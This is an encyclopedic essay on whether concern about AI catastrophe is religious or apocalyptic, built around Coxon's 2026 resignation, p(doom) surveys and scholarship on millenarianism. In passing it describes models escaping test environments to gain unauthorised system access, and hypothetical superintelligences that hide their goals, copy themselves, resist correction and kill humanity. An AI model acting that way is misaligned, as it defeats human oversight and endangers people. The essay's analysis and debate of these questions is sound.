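# The charge that concern about AI catastrophe is apocalyptic or religious

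## The charge and the claims inside it

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who take it seriously build or study AI for a living. Some critics say that these people hold a essentially religious belief in the end of the world, with a machine in the place of God, and mistake it for a technical forecast. Writers made much the same charge against believers in progress, revolutionaries and environmentalists long before anyone made it about AI.

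The charge reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post on X, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that they admit more fear in private than to the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Anthropic, agreed within minutes. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Three days later Coxon's post had more than 150 million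 views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

Critics on the right and the left have called concern about AI catastrophe doomsday belief or myth. On the right, Issues & Insights made the charge in the title of a 2026 editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*. On the left, Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* treated the threat as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

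Other critics said that the alarm was marketing. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic announcements a proven way for the industry to build hype and steer regulation. This objection fits awkwardly with the religious one, because someone who promotes the alarm without believing it is not acting from faith. Both could be true, of different people or of one person with mixed motives, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Money looks like a poor explanation in Coxon's case, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This suggests he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

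### What people who fear an AI catastrophe argue

Few of them are afraid of today's systems. In a follow-up that NDTV reported, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said the worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones still. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, progress could become too fast for people to supervise, and within a fairly short time there might be systems more capable than people at most things that matter, including acquiring money, influence and access to computers.

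The next step concerns what such systems would try to do. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, then observe how it behaves, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Samuel Marks, who works on the oversight of advanced models at Anthropic, wrote in support of Coxon that developers have methods to nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but none that robustly aligns them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has warned about AI for years, compare the difficulty to evolution. As UnHerd (2025) summarised their case, natural selection favoured humans who reproduced but produced humans who want sex and often use contraception. A process that rewards one result can produce a creature that wants something else, and nobody may notice until circumstances change.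 The analogy establishes that this can happen, but not how often it happens in training, where developers, unlike evolution, can examine what they have made and try again.

Suppose that a very capable system does end up with the wrong goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or rewrites the goal, so the system would have a reason to conceal what it wants, copy itself elsewhere and resist correction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon's post, stated the conclusion as a conditional. In remarks that appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment, and thought that most people could then die. (Discussions of AI "doom" also take in deliberate misuse, such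 as a group that uses AI to design a biological weapon. That danger needs no machine with goals of its own.)

There is some evidence for the early steps. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). Marks cites these incidents as severe misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. They do not show that a model had lasting aims it would defend against its makers, and the International AI Safety Report of 2026 judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. The case for catastrophe is therefore an extrapolation, and its critics and defenders disagree mostly about how far the evidence can be extrapolated.

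### Who holds the view, and how strongly

The concern is no longer confined to a fringe of the field. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). One can sign such a letter without thinking extinction likely. Campaigners with much less social standing than the heads of AI laboratories share the concern, and some members of one such group, Stop AI, have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

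The numbers people attach to the danger vary enormously. Insiders speak of p(doom), a personal best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects a number of these guesses:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
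| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate for work on AI | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% |

The top figure is roughly ten thousand times the bottom one. Part of the gap arises because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The exact figures also deserve little weight. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities, presumably including himself, are making a wild guess.

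Surveys also cover less famous researchers. In 2023 researchers asked 1,321 of their colleagues in AI about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, which indicates that a minority gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from its own audience at Harvard. That audience's median was around 50 per cent before the event began, probably in large part because people who attend an evening on AI extinction tend to be worried already. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that few put existential risk first among their concerns. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since a researcher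 can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something nearer and more probable.

The reasons experts disagree so much are in dispute. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes experts as split into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and gives low probabilities of catastrophe, and one that sees it as an agent people cannot control. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may keep estimates low. Equally, only people who are already worried may read the literature, and it is hard to distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at a single time.

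### Four claims in one charge

Critics who call all this religious tend to assert several things at once:

- Resemblance claim: AI warnings share features with religious end-of-the-world beliefs. Beth Singler, a scholar of digital religion at the University of Zurich, compares the Singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding and control of events, with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up from a dying world, in a debate that The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports.
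- Descent claim: AI warnings derive historically from religious ideas. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* traces faults in the academic study of existential risk to transhumanism, the project of transcending human limits through technology, and draws on scholarship that treats transhumanism as a religious movement.
- Behaviour claim: the people who hold these views act as members of apocalyptic movements or cults do. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, tells the history of the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky from which much of the concern about AI came, under headings such as "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles".
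- Discrediting inference: since one or more of these claims is true, the warnings deserve less belief. The editors of Issues & Insights take this step when they write that they would be concerned about Coxon's warning had they not heard countless others like it.

Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone can test the resemblance claim by comparing the texts. The descent claim is harder to test because two groups can arrive at similar pictures independently, so a historian has to show who read or taught whom. The behaviour claim needs evidence of conduct, such as how a group recruits, how it treats members who doubt, and what it does when a predicted date passes. None of this evidence is about machines, but the discrediting inference ends in a judgement about how far to believe a forecast of what machines will do. It therefore needs a further premise that connects the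 character of a belief, or of its holders, to its chance of being true. Critics often leave that premise unstated.

A medical example shows that a warning's religious features don't determine whether it is true. A doctor tells a patient to stop drinking, and talks like a preacher about temptation, a coming reckoning and new life for those who repent. The doctor learned these phrases from a grandfather who preached against alcohol, and belongs to a circle of physicians who meet every week, revere their founder and drop any colleague who drinks a glass of wine. The warning resembles religious teaching, descends from it and comes from a group that behaves like a religious one. But the patient's scan shows advanced scarring of the liver. Whether more drinking will kill the patient depends on the liver, and a colleague who never used religious language would have to give the same advice after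 reading the same scan.

The example favors the doctor because there is a scan. Without it, the patient would have only the doctor's word, and the sermon and the weekly circle would start to matter. If the doctor gives every patient the same warning, healthy or sick, the warning carries no information about this patient. That is a reason to disregard the doctor, but the liver is still as likely to be scarred as it was before the appointment.

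AI catastrophe falls somewhere between the two versions. There is an argument that anyone may examine, and there are observations of how current models behave, but nobody can inspect a system that does not yet exist. Most people also cannot check the technical steps themselves and have to rely on testimony. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the motives of company executives do not bear on how smart machines would behave. This is correct about the machines, but it is less help to a reader who must decide whom to trust. That reader can fairly ask about the people making the claims, as long as the answers are not mistaken for answers about the technology.

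Some people who compare concern about AI to religion do not conclude that the danger is unreal. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) describes AI safety researchers as unsettling people who secretly enjoy the apocalypse, but explicitly declines to judge whether their predictions are true. Aleteia's *Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026), a Catholic reflection on the Coxon affair, compares Coxon's post to earlier warnings of the end, but still argues that AI companies should be kept from building systems that could target people. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who debated with Singler, argued that religious language around AI is no reason to dismiss the danger.

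Critics aim the charge at optimists about AI as well as at people who fear it. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, complained to Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that in current talk AI will either make people immortal or kill them all, with nothing in between. Gilman applies the diagnosis to "doomer and rapture-expecting alike" ("doomer" is a label, often hostile and sometimes adopted, for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe). *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* likewise calls the quarrel between prophets of abundance and prophets of extinction sectarian, because both sides expect language models to acquire god-like powers. So if the discrediting inference worked, an optimist who wants AI built as fast as possible could not use it against doomers without also undermining the promise of a golden age. Kelly himself expects slow,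 uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems. The inference would not count against that forecast, but the forecast would still need evidence about the technology.

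## What counts as millenarian or apocalyptic, and whether AI risk fits

Whether warnings about AI resemble religious ones depends on which features of religion one looks for. In everyday speech almost any large disaster is "apocalyptic", so by that standard the comparison is true but uninformative. Historians and biblical scholars use narrower definitions, which differ in places, and some views about AI fit them much better than others.

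### Cohn's five marks

Millenarianism began as a doctrine within Christian eschatology, the teaching about the end of history, judgement and what follows. The Book of Revelation foretells that Christ will return and reign on earth for a thousand years before the Last Judgement. Many early Christians expected to live to see it. In the twentieth century, anthropologists, sociologists and some historians applied the word to other movements with similar hopes.

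Norman Cohn (1957), in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, studied revolutionary sects among the poor of western Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. In a revised edition Cohn wrote that millenarian movements always picture salvation as:

- collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- terrestrial: it happens on this earth and not in some heaven elsewhere;
- imminent: it will come both soon and suddenly;
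- total: it will transform life on earth so completely that the result is perfection, not just an improvement;
- miraculous: supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

All five marks describe the salvation rather than a disaster. Many of the medieval rebels in Cohn's book did look forward to a final massacre of the Jews, the clergy or the rich, but they expected it to make way for a kingdom without suffering or sin, where the poor would be the saints. Critics can easily overlook this when they apply the marks to AI, because a disaster can also be collective, earthly, imminent and total.

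Later scholars loosened the definition. Catherine Wessinger allows the salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly, and she counts secular cases, such as groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism*, from CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements, summarises her work. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, concedes that scholars use the word so variously that any exact definition is partly a decision about how to use it. For the argument about AI, it is sensible to keep Cohn's first four marks and treat the fifth as optional, because requiring the fifth would rule out every secular view from the start. Millenarianism is then the expectation that the present world will soon be swept away and replaced by a perfected one, for a group and on earth.

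### Apocalypse as a kind of writing

"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek word for revelation. In the 1970s, a group of biblical scholars examined the texts from roughly 250 BCE to 250 CE that anyone had classed as apocalypses and listed their recurring features. No text had all of them. Collins (1979), in *Apocalypse*, used the few features that every text shared to define an apocalypse as "a genre of revelatory literature with a narrative framework", in which an otherworldly being passes a revelation to a human recipient. The revelation discloses a transcendent reality that extends in time to a final salvation still to come and in space to a supernatural world that already exists.

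Collins deliberately left the end of the world out of this definition. Many ancient apocalypses deal only with what happens to individuals after death and describe no change to the cosmos. Reviews of past history, tours of heaven and false attribution to an ancient sage such as Enoch are common but optional. The most consistent element of the hoped-for future is personal life after death, which Collins found stated explicitly in all but two of the texts.

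A worldview can have this structure without anyone writing an apocalypse. *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes Collins's later definition of apocalypticism as "the ideology of a movement that shares the conceptual structure of the apocalypses". It also quotes a fuller account by Lorenzo DiTommaso, in which a transcendent reality defines everything that exists but stays almost wholly hidden, and two irreconcilable forces, usually good and evil, structure the present. On this view, history has a secret order that a few people have learned, and it is moving towards a final crisis and judgement. CDAMM's *Apocalypticism* adds that such ideas appear in many texts outside the genre, which is why scholars regularly call early Christianity an apocalyptic movement whether or not it had yet produced an apocalypse. A forecast about AI could therefore be called apocalyptic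 even if it contains no supernatural beings such as angels.

The hope of salvation is harder to leave out of a definition of apocalypticism. Cornwall, reviewing Collins's 2026 book in *Apocalypticism as a Worldview in Ancient Judaism*, reports that the end in this literature always leads to a new creation or new life. Collins also distinguishes apocalypticism from millenarianism, though the two overlap. For example, a believer who hopes to join the angels after death may have no interest in a perfect kingdom on earth.

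In *The Paradox of Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, Ben Jones (2022) describes cataclysmic apocalyptic thought as a combination of four beliefs: that the present is corrupt, that a crisis is coming, that a divine force guides the crisis, and that a lasting utopia follows. In the secular form, human or natural forces guide the crisis instead. The more perfect a society is, the less feasible it looks, which is a problem for anyone who wants a perfect one. The expected crisis solves this problem by making utopia seem feasible, since it would sweep away everything that stands in the way. People who hold this view therefore tend to welcome the crisis.

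Other scholars use the word almost the opposite way. In his chapter on millennial thinking in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), James Hughes reserves "apocalypticism" for the pessimistic expectation that the bad event will be cataclysmic or even the end of history. A forecast of human extinction is therefore apocalyptic by definition in Hughes's usage, but lacks an essential part of what Collins means by the word. Two scholars could agree about everything in such a forecast and still disagree about whether it is apocalyptic.

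### Catastrophe first, or progress first

Christians who believe in the millennium have long disagreed about the order of events. Premillennialists think Christ will return before the millennium. In their account, the world gets steadily worse, the Antichrist rules over a time of tribulation, and God rescues the righteous before the perfect age begins. Hughes describes them as generally fatalists, who think people cannot prevent these events or change their timing, and can only save as many souls as possible beforehand. Postmillennialists think people must accomplish certain things first, and that Christian effort will establish the kingdom or at least hasten it. Hughes connects this belief with campaigns against slavery and alcohol.

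CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* applies the distinction to technology. It treats the hope that AI will bring immortality, peace and plenty as a form of postmillennialism, since people build the golden age themselves, and the fear that AI will wipe out humanity as a form of apocalyptic thinking.

The first half of this fits well, but the second fits less well, because a premillennialist expects a perfect age after the catastrophe and someone who expects extinction does not. The two also differ over what people can do. Most of those who warn about AI have expectations as grim as a premillennialist's, but their confidence in human effort is closer to a temperance campaigner's, and they are trying to prevent the catastrophe through research, regulation or treaties.

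### Prophecy and apocalypse

In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people fast and repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. His announcement, though worded as a prediction, worked as a warning. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks makes the general point in a passage in Sefaria's *The Prophetic Voice*, where he says that a prediction succeeds when it comes true, whereas "if a prophecy comes true it has failed". The biblical prophet describes what will happen unless people change.

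In *Prophecy, apocalyptic, and the historical hour*, the philosopher Martin Buber (1957) contrasted this kind of speech with apocalyptic, in which the course of history is already fixed and the seer reports it. His is the best-known version of the contrast, and he also used it to classify political movements. According to *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse*, Buber saw prophecy in socialists who founded voluntary communities and trusted in human agency, and apocalypse in Marxists who trusted in the grand tendencies of history.

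Readers of an apocalyptic text cannot prevent the coming crisis, because the future is fixed, but they can choose which side they will be on when it comes. Revelation, for example, urges Christians to stay faithful until death and promises them the crown of life.

By this test most AI warnings are prophecies. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional sentence, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Christiano's warning about losing control of superintelligence is also conditional. But a person can give a conditional warning while feeling almost sure that the condition will be met, as Yudkowsky does. The practical difference between a warning and a fixed fate is then small, though it doesn't vanish, since a fatalist would have no reason to campaign for a treaty. Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions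 of the next apocalypse*, finds the same tension in narratives about both AI and climate change, which portray catastrophe as inevitable and yet avoidable through action now. The two claims are consistent if "inevitable" means "inevitable on the present course", but speakers often drop the qualification.

Conditional warnings are also hard to judge afterwards. CDAMM recalls the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000 and cause social and economic chaos. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the repairs worked or the danger had been small all along.

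### Extinction as the opposite of apocalypse

The historian Thomas Moynihan, a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raises a more basic objection to the comparison. His 2020 history of the idea of human extinction argued that the idea is modern and distinct from religious apocalypse, and *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* restates the argument. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe by giving the wicked and the righteous what they deserve and revealing that earlier suffering had a point. Extinction ends that order, because the only creatures we know of that make moral judgements disappear, and a physical universe with no tendency to honour their values continues without them.

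Hughes's survey of the world's millennial traditions gives this some support, because it found few faiths that foretell an absolute and unredeemed end. Even Ragnarok, the Norse catastrophe in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth is destroyed, leaves survivors who live in peace on a new earth. Endings with nothing after them became popular only in more secular times, especially once nuclear weapons existed. Jones cites the theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who called the expectation of mass death without redemption "exterminism" to distinguish it from Christian hope.

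A critic might answer that the extinction story is an apocalypse without the second half, salvation, because the people who now tell it have stopped believing in God. This could be right about some of them, but it is a descent claim, about where the story came from. A critic who uses it to defend the resemblance claim concedes a good deal, because salvation is what Cohn's marks describe and what Collins found in every apocalypse.

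Moynihan has since qualified the argument. He now thinks that questions about the final fate of morality in the universe tempt people to stretch otherwise sensible ideas until they satisfy needs that religion created. His example is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan suggests that people feel cheated of an inheritance only if some part of them still believes they were owed it. He suspects he made the same mistake in the conclusion of his 2020 book, which considered whether intelligence might have a duty to triumph over nature. He has not withdrawn the distinction, and he still thinks AI systems may pose existential risks, but he concludes that people should watch for distortions in how they frame those risks.

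### Six cases

The definitions are easier to judge against particular views, four of them about AI and two with nothing religious about them.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicts that exponential growth in computing will lead to the Singularity by about 2045. In CDAMM's account of Kurzweil's writings, machines increase their own intelligence, humans and computers merge, and the universe eventually becomes intelligent in the last of six epochs of cosmic evolution. Kurzweil jokes about the resemblance to religious prophecy in one of his books, which includes a photograph of him as a street prophet holding a sign that announces the Singularity. According to Hughes, most others who expect the Singularity angrily reject the comparison and say they are only extrapolating from evidence.

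Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with unintended goals to kill everyone, and are much surer of the outcome than of the date.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes events almost month by month (they have since revised the dates). AI systems take over the work of AI research and soon become superintelligent. The story then has two endings. In one, the developers keep racing, and a system that has been hiding its goals kills humanity. In the other, they slow down in time and build a system that obeys them. Enormous wealth and the settlement of space follow, but a very small group ends up with most of the power.

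Other writers expect no single event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises two such accounts. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems gradually replace people as workers, makers of culture and officials, and institutions that no longer depend on people slowly stop serving them. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate and weaken society until it collapses.

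The two control cases are an astronomer's calculation that a very large asteroid will strike the earth in eleven years, and a climate model of nuclear winter in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures fall and harvests fail worldwide.

| Feature | Kurzweil's Singularity | *If Anyone Builds It* | *AI 2027* | Gradual loss of control | Asteroid warning | Nuclear-winter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
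| Affects humanity as a whole, on earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends or transforms human life | Transforms | Ends | One or the other | Ends human control, or society | Ends | Devastates |
| Soon | About 2045 | No date | Within years | Varies | Eleven years | No date |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, or only at the last stage | Yes | Yes |
| Promises a perfected world | Yes | No | In one ending, imperfectly | No | No | No |
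| An elect who are saved | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outcome fixed in advance | Nearly | No | No | Disputed | Unless someone deflects it | No |
| Source of the claim | Trends in computing | Argument about how AI systems acquire goals | Forecasts joined into a story | Social and economic reasoning | Measured orbit | Physics of smoke and climate |

The first two rows don't help distinguish religion from anything else, because any warning of total catastrophe concerns everybody and involves a drastic break with life as it is. The asteroid warning would meet four of Cohn's five marks if catastrophe were substituted for salvation. Critics who point out that AI warnings foresee a sudden end for all humanity are right, but this is no more reason to compare those warnings with Revelation than to compare an astronomer's warning about an asteroid with it.

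Nearness and suddenness are slightly better signs of apocalyptic thinking, because some warnings lack them, as the gradual accounts of AI catastrophe do. But ordinary physical dangers can also be near and sudden. The features that distinguish religious endings are a guaranteed redeemed world, a group chosen to enjoy it, a future that nobody can alter, and knowledge from a source beyond human reach.

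Kurzweil's vision of the future comes closest to millenarianism. The salvation it promises is collective, earthly, fairly near and complete, and includes the escape from death that Collins found in nearly every apocalypse. Hughes also sees something like an elect in it, since people who adopt life-extending technology early enough may survive to have their minds copied into machines, while the rest may be left behind. The vision is postmillennial in the sense that people build the future, although Kurzweil also treats the Singularity as the destiny of the universe, which gives human decisions a smaller role. His vision lacks supernatural help and a revealed source, and relies instead on a law of accelerating technological change, which may be wrong, but which anyone can check against the history of computing.

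*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits the millenarian or apocalyptic pattern badly. It predicts no redeemed world, and its title rules out an elect, since people who heeded the warning would die along with those who dismissed it. The catastrophe is not a moral judgement either. Yudkowsky and Soares blame AI companies for recklessness, but the superintelligence they describe would kill everyone, guilty or not, without meaning to punish anyone.

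The accounts of gradual catastrophe fit the apocalyptic pattern least, except perhaps in their determinism. Jedlička criticizes them as technologically deterministic because they leave out the resistance, conflict and political reversals one would expect from people who saw that they were losing control of their institutions. If this is right, these accounts are closer to a fixed apocalypse in this respect than the more dramatic warnings are. But economists and sociologists also write deterministic theories, and people don't usually call those prophecy.

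### Two objections to the test

The table has no row for a supernatural agent because every entry would be "no". A critic could object that superintelligence plays the same role, since its abilities have no clear limit, nobody can predict its methods, and humans are helpless before it. Moynihan sees a real similarity between this idea and the thought of late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who frightened people by imagining a God free of every constraint that human reason or morality might suggest.

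The similarity may explain why some readers find the idea of superintelligence familiar, but the powerful being plays a very different role in each case. In an apocalypse, a being from another world tells the seer about the end, whereas a warning about AI is about the powerful being itself, whose existence is one of the things the person giving the warning has to argue for.

Lagerkvist and colleagues make the second objection, about the source. They read the posts, books and interviews of AI leaders the way biblical scholars read texts, and conclude that these leaders play the role of ancient prophets by claiming to see what is coming, warning of doom and offering a way through it. On this reading, talk about AI includes, at least to some degree, a figure with special knowledge of an imminent transformation. They add that the leaders draw on a shared template without knowing it, and that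 none of them openly claims a place in the Jewish or Christian tradition.

This makes their reading hard to test. Jones discusses the problem in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, using the example of a speech in which George W. Bush said that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. One scholar interpreted this as a coded reference to Revelation, where sinners hide from the wrath of God. That may be right, but there really were caves in Afghanistan, and accounts of war often resemble apocalyptic imagery without borrowing from it. Jones proposes that scholars study only writers who explicitly mention apocalyptic ideas and their appeal. That rule is probably too strict, because it would exclude writers who were influenced by these ideas but never mention them. Still, tone and posture alone are weak evidence of influence, because anyone who sees a danger before others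 do will say that something is coming, and will usually suggest what to do about it.

The last row of the table shows a real difference between AI and the controls. Other astronomers can measure the asteroid again, and physicists can test parts of the nuclear-winter model against the smoke from large wildfires. Nobody can run comparable checks on a superintelligence, so forecasts about it rest on longer chains of argument, and a listener has reason to be less confident in them. But many forecasts about untried technologies share this weakness, and a forecast that has it still rests on argument rather than revelation.

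### Where a promised paradise comes in

The resemblance is stronger when people expect that the same technology could either destroy humanity or perfect it. *AI 2027* describes both possibilities, and many people in AI safety have both in mind. Moynihan notes that some of them seem to expect an aligned AI to answer humanity's remaining questions, end its disagreements and help it fill the universe with conscious life. He compares this to the old Christian expectation of a happy and unchanging millennium after ordinary history ends. Someone with this hope fits Cohn's criteria fairly well, except that they don't expect a miracle, even if they talk about extinction in public.

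Most AI versions still differ from Revelation in how they relate catastrophe to paradise. In Revelation, the judgement and the kingdom both come, one after the other, with the wicked condemned and the faithful living in the new Jerusalem. In most AI versions, either the catastrophe or the paradise will happen, depending on what people do beforehand, and more or less everyone shares in it. The catastrophe contributes nothing to the paradise, so a person who longs for the paradise has every reason to prevent the catastrophe.

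A few writers, like premillennialists, see the end of the present world as the way to a better one. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that technological civilisation was forming a planetary mind, and wrote that its fulfilment required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes artificial descendants who outgrow humanity and may eventually make the earth uninhabitable for those who stay behind, while some people manage to join the expansion into space. Hughes reads this as tribulation and damnation for the late adopters and a millennium for the elect. Moynihan finds a similar pattern in some accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. At least a few say they welcome the replacement of human beings by a greater intelligence, though he suspects that some say so mainly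 to attract attention. Most people who hold these views look forward to the change, whereas people who warn of an AI catastrophe are trying to prevent one.

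## What scholars of religion have found in writing about AI

Most academic work on the resemblance between religion and writing about AI goes back to Robert Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci teaches religious studies at Knox College in Illinois. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he recalled planning a dissertation on religion, science and art, and choosing robotics as the science because he thought robots were cool. The roboticists he read were writing about immortality and the resurrection of the dead.

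### A paradise for uploaded minds

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robotics and AI, a genre he called "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, made the comparison in more detail. His ancient texts include Revelation, Paul's letters and the Jewish apocalypses 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, and his main modern texts are Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*.

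The ancient believers felt alienated because evil ruled the world and good people suffered. Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated from the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. In the ancient texts God defeats evil and founds a purified kingdom, while in the modern ones ever faster computers create a virtual world for intelligent machines. Paul's Christians receive glorified bodies, and Moravec and Kurzweil tell their readers to expect to live for ever as software, once the patterns of their brains have been copied into machines. They also predict that, with enough computing power, these uploaded minds will bring back the dead by simulating them. In both cases the outcome is more or less guaranteed, by God's plan or by a law of technological progress.

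The order of events matches too. In Revelation, Christ's thousand-year reign comes before the New Jerusalem. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the AI books also have two stages, first a comfortable paradise on earth and then the end of biological life.

The resemblance claim is strong for these books, because the parallels concern their central promises and Kurzweil himself calls his work a spiritual quest. It fits some related authors less well, such as Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

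Geraci also argues that the hope of uploading minds descends from apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture, and he supports this by contrasting the West with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and in the early days of industrial robotics Shinto priests often performed rituals when a factory installed its first robots. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Robots there had a place in the sacred order without having to offer people an escape from it. The contrast is suggestive, but Geraci is comparing Western books about the far future with Japanese treatment of robots that already existed, and the two cultures differ in much besides religion. He says the Japanese work needs considerably more data, and admits that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload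 minds by studying ancient Christianity.

Geraci's 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, added interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. The ideas had spread unevenly. In a survey he promoted through a robotics website, 30 per cent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, though people who answer such a survey are probably keener than most. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old workplace, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He concluded that robotics research mostly does not depend on those claims.

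### From salvation to extinction

Geraci told Hunger for Wholeness that the main authors he studied had a "profoundly hopeful story" about technology making the kind of world everyone wants to live in. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a 2022 book, he describes apocalyptic believers in general as fundamentally optimistic, because they expect a new world to put right what is wrong with this one. He would rather call Hollywood's disaster films "eschatological" than apocalyptic, since they show the end of the old world without the start of a new one.

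By these standards, a forecast that AI will kill everyone is eschatological but not apocalyptic, and little of Geraci's comparison applies to it. People who make this forecast usually want biological life to continue. Moravec expects machines to cure people of their alienation, whereas in the forecast they are the danger, and nobody gets a new body. Both views rest on the premise that machines could improve themselves until they far exceed human beings, but one can accept that premise without expecting salvation from it.

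Some people who worry about AI catastrophe also hope that an aligned AI will bring a paradise. The comparison with apocalyptic religion is evidence about that hope, but it doesn't explain why they think AI is dangerous.

Beth Singler has studied hope and fear together. In a symposium introduced by Geraci and Robinson, she argued, according to their summary, that anxiety lies at the root of both. Singler worked as an ethnographer, observing communities instead of comparing books. Her example of existential hope was a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, with about sixty active participants, where one speaker urged the audience to use technology to phase out suffering. When Singler suggested to some attendees that their search for an ultimate ground of the good sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

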